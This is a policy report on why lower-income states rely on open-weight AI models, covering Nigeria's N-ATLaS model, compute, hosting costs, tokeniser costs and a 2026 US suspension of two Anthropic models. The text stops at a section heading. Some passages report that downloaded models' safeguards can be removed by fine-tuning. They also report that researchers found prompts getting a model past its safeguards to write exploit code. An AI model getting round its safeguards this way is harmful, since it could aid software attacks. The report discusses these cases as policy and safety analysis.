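# Open-weight AI models in lower-income countries: why states depend on them and what this means for safety policy

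## What open-weight models are and how countries get access to AI

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models run only on servers that their developer controls or approves, and users access them through an app or a programming interface. The timeline of key open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and its entries for January to August 2026 all come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. By September 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). For a government that cannot afford to train a leading model, open-weight models may be the closest substitute for having its own.

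In 2025, Nigeria's communications ministry needed a model that worked in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba as well as English. TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM* (2025) reported that the minister, Bosun Tijani, admitted to struggling with the cost of the scientific know-how and the geopolitics around it. The ministry and its contractor, Awarri Technologies, downloaded Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on about 392 million tokens of text. Awarri's model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, shows that some of that text was translated with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models. Nigeria's national model was therefore built with one American company's published weights and the closed services of two others. Human raters gave it an average of 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and only 2.69 in Yoruba.

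Other public bodies are at an earlier stage of the same decision. Quenum and Njoya (2026) reported in *Tanzania Advances Kiswahili AI Model to Broaden Digital Access* that Tanzania's ICT Commission is leading work on a Kiswahili model. In Malawi, a World Bank project with Gates Foundation funding has gathered about 7,000 hours of Chichewa radio for training models, according to The Nation's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project*.

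### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Developers train the network by feeding it examples, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a file of numbers. The Nigerian model has about 8 billion weights, which take up some 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

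The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. Companies that sell access usually charge by the token. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

Training happens in stages of very different sizes. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, for instance in one language. Nigeria's fine-tuning set held about 200,000 examples each for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and about 318,000 for English. A ministry and a local firm can manage fine-tuning on this scale. Fine-tuning can also work well. *BYOL* (2026) describes a method that, when applied to Chichewa and Māori, produced models that outperformed strong multilingual ones by 12%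 on average across 12 benchmarks, without losing their ability in English.

Inference means running a trained model to get answers. A ministry fine-tunes a model once, or once a year, but it needs hardware for inference every hour the service is open. Models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer need more of this hardware.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Bengio and colleagues describe openness as a scale. At the closed end, the developer keeps a model entirely to itself. The next levels are access through an app, access through a programming interface, and access through an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model. At all of these levels the developer keeps the weights, even when a customer has paid to fine-tune them. At the more open levels, the developer publishes the weights, and sometimes the training data and code as well.

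"Open source" has a stricter meaning than most news coverage gives it. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the full code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included this information about training data. A few models go much further than releasing weights, including OLMo from the American institute Ai2. A ministry that has only the weights can run and fine-tune a model, but it cannot rebuild the model or check how much Yoruba text was in the training data.

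People use these terms loosely, as in the case of Nigeria's model. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy announced it as open-source in *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri to Advance Languages*, but the licence bars military and intelligence use and limits each organisation to 1,000 active users in any 30 days. Organisations that want more users must get a commercial licence, so a health service in Benin, where many people speak Yoruba, would need Nigeria's permission to serve more than 1,000 patients in that period. Techsoma, a technology news site, reported that Nigeria had built the model from scratch, but the model card contradicts this. Specialists also make mistakes about openness. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that users can run open-weight models with the full training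 data, when in fact developers seldom publish that data.

### Four routes to a model

A state can train its own model, use a closed service, use an open-weight model that someone else hosts, or download and host one itself. These options differ in who controls each stage.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who owns the hardware | Who sees the data | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | The state | The state, or a cloud company that rents it out | The state | The state, or the cloud company |
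| Closed service | The developer | The developer or its cloud partner | The developer | The developer, or a government with power over it |
| Hosted open model | The host, and anyone else with a copy | The host | The host | The host, but users can take the same weights elsewhere |
| Self-hosting | The user | The user, or a cloud company that rents it out | The user | The user, or the cloud company |

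Training its own model gives a state the most control, but few states can afford it because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller national models are possible. A Swiss public consortium trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code, but Switzerland is one of the world's richest countries.

A closed service requires the least from the user. Some are free, and a ministry needs no chips of its own and hardly any engineers. But every question a citizen types goes to the developer's servers, and if the service ends, the ministry has no copy of the model to keep running.

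Hosting companies offer a middle option. They run open-weight models on their own machines and sell the answers, and they choose which models to offer. The official page for Nigeria's model lists no company that runs it, although a commercial host lists a copy from another account, compressed to an 8-bit format (Featherless AI's *n-atlas-llm*, 2025). The main advantage of using a hosting company is that a customer can move to another host and keep the same model. This is easy with a popular model, but a Hausa or Chichewa model may have one host or none, in which case customers can't easily switch.

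Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on hardware that the user owns, or rents and controls. *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons*, from the Portulans Institute, describes a project in Malawi that lets people report emergencies by basic phone. The project fine-tunes Whisper, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI, on Chichewa recordings, and uses servers in the country to pick out keywords from the calls. The same source reports that 73% of Malawians lack regular internet access, so a service that relied on callers' own connections would miss most of them. Self-hosting can also keep sensitive data on the premises, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists as a general benefit of open weights. Rented hardware gives the user somewhat less control, because the cloud company cannot recall the model but can end the rental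 and leave the user with nowhere to run it.

In practice states mix the routes. Nigeria used closed services to prepare its data and an open-weight model as its base.

### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Safeguards against harmful use come in two kinds. Developers build model-level safeguards into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by removing dangerous material from the training data. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include filters on its inputs and outputs, identity checks on customers, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts.

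When a user downloads an open-weight model, the file contains only the safeguards built into the model itself. A developer can publish a filter next to the weights, but the user has to choose to run it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The developer's identity checks and monitoring do not cover downloaded copies, because they depend on requests passing through its servers. Tse and colleagues add that developers cannot track what happens to a model after release, so they cannot trace abuse back to its source. Users can also remove the safeguards inside the weights by fine-tuning the model.

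Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Websites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

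A ministry's protection therefore depends on how it gets access to a model. With a closed service, it gets both kinds of protection, on the developer's terms. With a hosted open model, it gets what is in the weights plus whatever the host has added, though the host can also weaken that protection. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that if hosts let app developers attach their own instructions to every user's prompt and handle these carelessly, developers could get around the model's guardrails. A ministry that hosts the model itself has to supply the filters and monitoring, in languages for which few ready-made filters exist. Awarri's model card reports scores for fluency, accuracy and bias, but no test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after fine-tuning.

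### Which states count as lower-income

Lower-income states are those the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that the Bank sorts countries every July by the previous year's gross national income per person, smoothing out short-term swings in exchange rates. For the year to June 2027, low income means $1,175 or less and lower-middle income means $1,176 to $4,635, according to *World Bank Income Classification, 2026* (2026) from Shankar IAS Parliament, an exam-preparation site. Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status* confirms that upper-middle income starts at $4,636.

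Countries move between income classes, and not always because they have become richer. In 2026 Viet Nam, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Jordan and Micronesia left the lower-middle-income group, so AI studies from those countries no longer count as studies of lower-income states. Togo rose from low to lower-middle income mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, and the change gave its government no additional computers.

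Much of the writing about AI in the "Global South" concerns places with far more money and computing power than Togo or Malawi. The Gulf monarchies are high-income, and Brazil is upper-middle income, as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Mapped* shows. India belongs in the group because it is lower-middle income by the World Bank's measure, but income per person is a poor guide to what a state of more than 1.4 billion people can spend in total. India also already has a national programme that builds language models, so a result from India may not apply to Senegal. Surveys can also leave out the poorest regions. Mozilla's table of the obstacles that 1,411 developers face has rows for eight regions but none for Africa.

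### Two meanings of dependence

"Dependence" on open-weight models can mean that a country's developers use them heavily, or that they would have no good substitute if the supply stopped. Downloads and surveys measure use, but they are weak evidence about substitutes, because people also heavily use things they could easily replace.

Munga reports that the developer of Uganda's Sunflower model built it on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then used Google's Gemma for newer work. The developer could therefore replace Qwen despite having used it heavily. But Gemma is also an open-weight model, so the switch doesn't show whether the developer could do without open weights. The emergency line in Malawi is a small user by any count, yet it might struggle to find a replacement.

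A Brookings essay on AI safety research in Africa argues that African researchers who rely on shared models lack substitutes for them. They therefore depend on developers, who alone decide what to share, and on the developers' home governments, which the essay describes as increasingly protective. Not all of this is about open weights, because the essay's term "open-access AI" also includes models available only through a programming interface, and that access can end overnight.

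Downloaded weights do not disappear in that way. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, Nigeria would still have its model and the Llama-3 weights it is built on, which date from April 2024, but it would lose access to future base models. Nigeria therefore depends more on new releases if old models lose their value quickly and if no closed service can do the same work in Hausa at a price the ministry can afford.

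## What a lower-income state can afford to train, run or rent

A ministry that downloads a model also needs machines to run it. Few lower-income states have many, and the best open-weight models now need more than a small state is likely to own.

### Where the computing power is

Large models run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the majority of them. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counts the cloud regions (clusters of data centres near a named city) where customers could rent GPUs from six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. The six companies had cloud regions in only 39 countries, and regions with GPUs in only 30. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs.

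The 2024 study sorts countries into three classes. "Compute North" countries have chips good enough for training, "Compute South" countries have older chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no GPUs in the public cloud. Every low-income state was in this last class. By the World Bank's current income classes, India is the only lower-income state among the 39. It had three regions with GPUs, one of which offered the A100, a 2020 chip suitable for training. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, was the only African country on the list, and its one GPU region offered the V100, a 2017 chip.

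The count covers regions rather than chips, and the cloud companies would not tell the researchers how many GPUs each region had. It leaves out smaller cloud companies, private clusters and government machines, so the servers behind Malawi's emergency line would not appear in it. A developer in Malawi can also rent a GPU in Johannesburg or Frankfurt, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the state can't easily enforce its own rules on machines in another country.

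The OECD now maintains an updated version of this count. It automatically queries seven cloud companies, though not yet Huawei, which the original census included. It grades each site by its best chip and rates the V100 as able to fine-tune models as well as run them, so even the older chips in the Compute South are enough for a project like Nigeria's.

The research group Epoch AI measures chips instead of regions. Its customs-based estimate from October 2026, listed in *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share at about 90%, which matches Epoch AI's May 2025 finding for GPU clusters. The lower combined share in the October 2026 estimate does not show that computing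 power has spread, because that estimate counts imported chips rather than clusters.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts that capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Sixteen H100s would be a large purchase for a ministry in Malawi, but they are about one millionth of the world's capacity.

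### Power, connections, currency and staff

A state that buys chips also needs a reliable power supply to run them. A server with eight recent accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts, day and night. According to the World Bank, fewer than one in five people in Malawi had electricity in 2023. Nigeria's national grid collapsed about a dozen times in 2024. After a power cut, a large model stays offline until it has been reloaded. One user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 accelerators reported, on Moonshot AI's page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the model took 13 minutes to load and start.

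A state can download a small model even over a slow connection. At 10 megabits a second, a 4-gigabyte model takes just under an hour. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take more than two weeks, but the state would only have to download it once, and could instead have the files flown in on a disk. Giving the public access to a model is harder, wherever it runs, because most Malawians lack regular internet access.

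Accelerators, cloud rentals and tokens are priced in dollars, while governments collect taxes in local currency. A dollar cost about 460 naira in early June 2023, before Nigeria let its currency float, and about 1,500 by early 2025. A service that cost $10,000 a month therefore went from 4.6 million naira to 15 million, though its dollar price stayed the same. A ministry that already owns its hardware avoids this increase except on spare parts and replacements, but a ministry that rents hardware has to pay it even if the model is free.

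Skilled staff may be the hardest thing to import. The same Kimi K3 user had to abandon one of the two main programs for serving models because a fault made it use too much memory. The user then worked around failures in the network settings and the shared file system. A ministry with one engineer may be unable to fix problems like these, which a specialist can solve in a few days.

### What it costs to train a leading model

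The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. These estimates cover only the hardware and energy for the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the computing used to serve its customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

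The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its annual national income is at most $1,175 a person, which comes to $23.5 billion for a country of 20 million people. A single $500 million training run would cost such a country more than 2% of its annual income. Nigeria is much larger, but its 2025 federal budget was 54.99 trillion naira, about $36 billion at the time, which is less than Anthropic's current annualized spending on computing.

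Cheap electricity would do very little to help a state develop a leading model. Epoch AI found in 2024 that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 29–49% for research staff. A state with plenty of hydropower would still have to import the chips and compete for the researchers. It would also have to spend more each year to keep up, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows two to three and a half times a year.

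A state that follows the leading developers could spend less than they do. Epoch AI points out that a follower can learn from the leaders what works and skip much of the experimenting. Even if it skipped all of it, the final training runs would still cost about $500 million, judging by OpenAI's 2024 figures. Much smaller models are cheaper to train and can perform well. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected. But most lower-income states may have little reason to train such a model when they can download one.

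### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a user has to fit its weights into fast memory. The amount follows from a simple rule:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. Users can then round the numbers to 8 bits or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This saves memory and usually costs some accuracy. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of Nigeria's:

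- at 16 bits: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB
- at 8 bits: 8 billion × 1 byte = 8 GB
- at 4 bits: 8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB

The rule matches real file sizes well. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 56.9 gibibytes (about 61 GB) in 16 bits and 29.0 gibibytes (about 31 GB) in 8 bits. The user also needs memory for the conversation, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

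Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weight files total about 1.56 TB. Moonshot AI's official model card, *Kimi K3*, states that the company releases the weights in a 4-bit format, which would take 1.4 TB at half a byte per parameter. The format also stores an 8-bit scaling number for every 32 parameters, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 TB. Most of the remaining difference comes from parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision, including the attention layers and the image component (listed in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*).

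Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Its network contains 896 blocks called experts, and for each token it uses 16 of them chosen for that token, plus two that it always uses. About 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, less than 4% of the total. This saves much of the calculation but no memory, because the next token may use different experts and so all of them must stay loaded.

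The largest open-weight models have grown quickly. DeepSeek R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. The largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Kimi K3, now the largest open-weight model, is four times the size of R1, so a ministry that bought a server for R1 cannot load Kimi K3 on it.

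### Holding Kimi K3 and serving it

The number of accelerators needed to load Kimi K3 depends on how much memory each one has. The guide *Kimi K3* from SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, lists 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips, 16 B200s or H200s, or 32 H100s. According to Runpod, a company that rents out accelerators, eight B200s have 1,536 GB in total, which is about 24 GB too little to load the model, even before counting any memory for conversations.

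People have run Kimi K3 on less hardware. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes using four desktop computers to run a version compressed to about 817 GB, or a little over two bits per parameter. This setup works well for a researcher examining the model but is unsuitable for a public service.

Moonshot recommends running the model on a "supernode" of 64 or more accelerators with very fast links between them, as SemiAnalysis reports from the company's technical blog and model card. That is at least eight times the smallest number of B300s that can load the model. Moonshot's reason, in Hyperstack's paraphrase, is that the model runs more efficiently when more chips share such links. Its hundreds of experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold the right experts and back. vLLM's guide, *Kimi K3*, also sets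 a minimum of eight accelerators but advises using several machines for production traffic.

The user with 16 H200s measured about 17 tokens a second when one person used the model, faster than most people read. With 54 requests at once, the whole cluster produced about 147 tokens a second, fewer than three per request, and a typical 512-token answer took a minute. Throughput was still rising at that point. Newer chips also do better, because H200s lack built-in support for the model's 4-bit format. Lambda, a cloud company, got 298 generated tokens a second from 16 B200s. Even so, a cluster that can hold the model may serve only a few dozen people at a time.

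### When self-hosting is cheaper than paying by the token

A paid service charges for what the customer uses. If the price is *p* dollars per million tokens and a ministry uses *V* million tokens a month, the bill is *p* × *V*. A ministry that hosts the model itself pays a fixed monthly cost *F* for hardware, power and staff, whether or not anyone asks the model anything. The two are equal when

*V* = *F* ÷ *p*

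Above this volume self-hosting is cheaper, provided the hardware can actually produce that many tokens.

Kimi K3 is not cheap to use, even though its weights are open. Moonshot AI charges $3.00 per million tokens of input, $0.30 per million for input stored from recent requests, and $15.00 per million tokens of output. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists the same prices at another host for immediate answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1, which was priced far below closed rivals by its developer. If a service reads four tokens for every one it writes, and none of the input is stored, the average price of K3 is (4 × $3 + $15) ÷ 5 = $5.40 per million tokens.

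For the rest, the table uses assumed round figures: $1 an hour to rent an accelerator that can run an 8-billion-parameter model, $3 an hour for each accelerator that Kimi K3 needs, 730 hours in a month, and $0.10 per million tokens for a small model from a hosting company. Actual rents depend on the chip, the contract and the month.

| Set-up | Fixed cost per month | Break-even against hosted Kimi K3 | Break-even against a hosted small model |
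|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 1 accelerator | $730 | 135 million tokens | 7.3 billion tokens |
| Small model, 1 accelerator and an engineer at $3,000 | $3,730 | 691 million tokens | 37.3 billion tokens |
| Kimi K3, 16 accelerators | $35,040 | 6.5 billion tokens | Not comparable |
| Kimi K3, 64 accelerators | $140,160 | 26 billion tokens | Not comparable |

Whether running the small model saves money depends on what the ministry would otherwise pay for. An accelerator that produces 1,000 tokens a second can produce at most 2.6 billion a month. Even at that volume, running it costs more than buying the same model's output from a hosting company at $0.10 per million tokens. But a ministry with its own Chichewa or Yoruba model may find no company that hosts it, and the alternative may then be a large general model at $5.40 per million tokens. Compared with that price, the small model covers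 its costs, including the engineer, at about a quarter of the accelerator's capacity. The saving is real only if the small model does the job well enough, which is more likely for picking out keywords in emergency calls than for giving legal advice.

The figures for Kimi K3 are much worse. Lambda's 16 B200s handled a combined 1,492 input and output tokens a second, or 3.9 billion a month if they never stopped. The break-even volume is 6.5 billion, so the cluster cannot reach it. At full load its tokens would cost about $9 per million, against $5.40 from Moonshot. For 64 accelerators to break even, each would have to handle about 154 tokens a second, around two-thirds more than Lambda's did. That may well be possible on the hardware Moonshot recommends, and it is presumably how hosts make money. But the service would also need demand for 26 billion tokens a month, or some 430,000 exchanges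 a day at 2,000 tokens each.

Few ministries have demand like that, and what they have comes mostly during office hours. A service that runs at full load for eight hours on 22 days a month uses its hardware 24% of the time. At that level of use, the cost of tokens from the 16-accelerator cluster rises from about $9 to about $37 per million. A hosting company avoids most of this increase by selling the idle hours to customers in other time zones. It can also offer discounts for work that can wait. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists batches of such work at 60% of the standard rate, which would raise the break-even volumes for Kimi K3 by two-thirds.

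For a state that owns its hardware, electricity costs much less than the assumed rent of the chips, even if an unreliable grid forces it to use diesel. Sixteen accelerators drawing 20 kilowatts use 14,600 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $2,900 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or $8,800 if the power comes from diesel at $0.60. Staff add proportionally more to the cost of a small model. Hiring one engineer multiplies the small model's fixed cost by five, but adds less than a tenth to the cost of 16 accelerators for Kimi K3. Several ministries would save more by sharing an engineer and running their small models on the same few machines than by looking for cheaper electricity.

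These figures don't account for non-financial reasons for self-hosting, such as keeping medical records in the country. For such reasons, a government may reasonably pay $9 for what it could buy for $5.40, but $37 is harder to justify.

### Why the same text costs more in some languages

All these prices are per token, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokeniser, has a fixed vocabulary. Developers build this vocabulary from the character sequences that occur most often in a large body of text, most of which is usually in English and a few other languages. A common English word is therefore often one token, while the tokeniser splits words from languages that were rare in that text into several pieces, sometimes down to single bytes.

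Writing systems add to this. Computers store an unaccented English letter in one byte, but each character of the Amharic script takes three. The Yoruba letter *ọ* with a high-tone mark can take five. A character like these may take up several tokens if the vocabulary has no entry for it.

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues ran translations of the same sentences through the tokenisers of many models and found that the tokenised versions differed in length by up to 15 times. Tokenisers designed for many languages also had gaps, as did models that read single characters or bytes, where the encoded text was over four times as long in some languages as in others.

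Developers can fix much of this. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short text in 20 languages under its old and new tokenisers. The Gujarati version went from 145 tokens to 33 and the English one from 27 to 24, so Gujarati needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as English, down from more than five times. The 20 languages included several from India but not Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, Swahili or Chichewa.

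Suppose a health service answers 10 million messages a month, each of which would take 500 tokens in English. At $5.40 per million tokens, the monthly bill is $27,000. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, it is $81,000. Self-hosting does not remove this penalty, because the ministry's own hardware also processes text token by token and could serve only a third as many people. Answers also arrive more slowly, and the model can take in less text at once. A ministry should therefore compare what each model would cost on a translated sample of its own messages, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more in Amharic.

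### The memory shortage and models on phones

Running a small model on the user's phone avoids the cost of servers and works without internet access, but the phone's memory limits the model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 4 GB, which is all or most of the memory in many cheap phones, and the phone's other software needs some of that memory too. A 2-billion-parameter model, also at 4 bits, needs about 1 GB and is more realistic.

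Phones with enough memory to run an AI model are getting more expensive. The market researcher IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by about 29% in 2026, because AI data centres have bought up so many memory chips. IDC also expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). These are the phones that people in lower-income countries are most likely to buy. People will keep their old phones for longer, and makers may put less memory into cheap phones.

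The memory shortage also affects servers, because accelerators need large amounts of memory. The shortage weakens the case for waiting until hardware gets cheaper. It also makes connecting basic phones to a model on a server, as Malawi's emergency line does, look like a safer plan than running a model on the handset for services that have to reach poor households in the next two or three years.

### How far behind the affordable models are

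The cost of Kimi K3 would hardly matter if the models that a state can afford to run were nearly as good as the best ones. The gap between them has two parts, one between the best closed models and the best open ones, and another between the best open models and those that fit on one or two accelerators.

The first distance, between open and closed models, is small. Moonshot AI's model card compares Kimi K3 with closed models as they stood in July 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Kimi K3 scored 93.5, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell further behind on CritPt, a harder physics test, scoring 23.4 against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that the model trails both overall. The size of the lag depends on the skill. Mozilla's general estimate in September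 was about four months, while Epoch AI found in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Official British and American testers had also placed Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models in that area.

The second distance is harder to measure and probably more important for a ministry. The OLMo result shows that a model with 32 billion parameters can match a far larger one on several benchmarks. At 4 bits such a model needs about 16 GB, so it fits on a single accelerator. But a small model can store fewer facts, and developers tend to tune models for widely reported tests. Even large open models can score similarly on one test and very differently on another. In a SemiAnalysis comparison that uses each company's own figures, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra score 93.5 and 87.0 on GPQA Diamond, but 23.4 and 3.1 on CritPt.

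None of these tests is in Hausa or Chichewa. Nigeria's model scored much lower in Yoruba than in English, so working in a local language may hurt a small model's performance more than being several months behind the leaders does. Fine-tuning helps, as *BYOL* showed for Chichewa, but a larger model may have learned more of the language from its training data. A ministry can find out whether the fine-tuned small model or the larger one is better only by testing both on its own tasks. Such a test is cheap with the paid service, which charges a few dollars for a million tokens of Kimi K3.

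### Which models to run and which to rent

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that because computing power is concentrated, open weights are one of the main routes to AI capacity for the Global South. In this argument, states without GPUs can download and adapt smaller models that fit the hardware they have. The costs support this for small models. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly count control over inference as a form of sovereignty available to states that could never train a leading model. But only states with a great deal of money or demand can achieve this control for a model like Kimi K3.

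| Model size | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Hardware | Realistic route for a lower-income state |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 billion | 1 GB | A phone with memory to spare | Run it on handsets, where people have them |
| About 8 billion | 4 GB | A good laptop or one modest accelerator | Self-host |
| About 30 billion | 15 GB | One accelerator | Self-host |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek R1) | About 336 GB | One server with eight accelerators | Self-host in a large state or a shared national centre; otherwise rent |
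| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.56 TB in practice | At least 8 of the largest accelerators, 64 or more recommended | Buy by the token |

National circumstances matter most in the fourth row. At $3 an hour for each accelerator, a server for R1 would cost about $210,000 a year to rent. India or Nigeria can pay that, and so could a smaller state if a university, a health ministry and a tax office shared the server. Several much smaller models have come out since R1's release in January 2025, however, so a state should first check whether one of those would do.

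Falling prices may change which of these options a state can afford. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Work that needs a large model today may therefore soon run on a single accelerator. But that finding is for a fixed level of ability, and the newest open models have been getting larger. A state can expect to host a model with last year's abilities itself, but it will usually have to rent the best current open model, and the host decides how long to offer it. Moonshot, for example, plans to retire its entire K2 series from its own service by the end of December 2026, and customers who want to keep using K2 will have to find another host.

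## How access to closed models can be withdrawn, and how far open weights protect against it

Moonshot's customers know in advance when K2 will be withdrawn. But in June 2026, a US government order caused users of the two newest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to lose access to both in one evening. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave other governments a practical reason to see open weights as insurance against losing access to closed models.

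### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. It sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. In response to these prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

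The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The order also covered many foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers who used them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier, as Woodward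 and Rogoyski explain.

Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order cut foreigners off from a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

A second letter, on 26 June, let a list of named organisations use Mythos again, including their foreign employees, and also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed blocked. The first to regain access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back worldwide the next day, 19 days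 after the shutdown, with a stricter filter that also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still working with the government on giving its foreign partners access to Mythos.

The order made no distinction between allies and other countries, so a hospital in Malawi and a bank in Germany lost the same two models at the same time. Neither is likely to have lost much, because Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few public services can have depended on it. But a similar order could cover a model that a ministry had used for years. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity plans don't cover this risk, because the supplier hasn't failed and cannot fix the problem. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and lower-income states have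 less influence in Washington than France does.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

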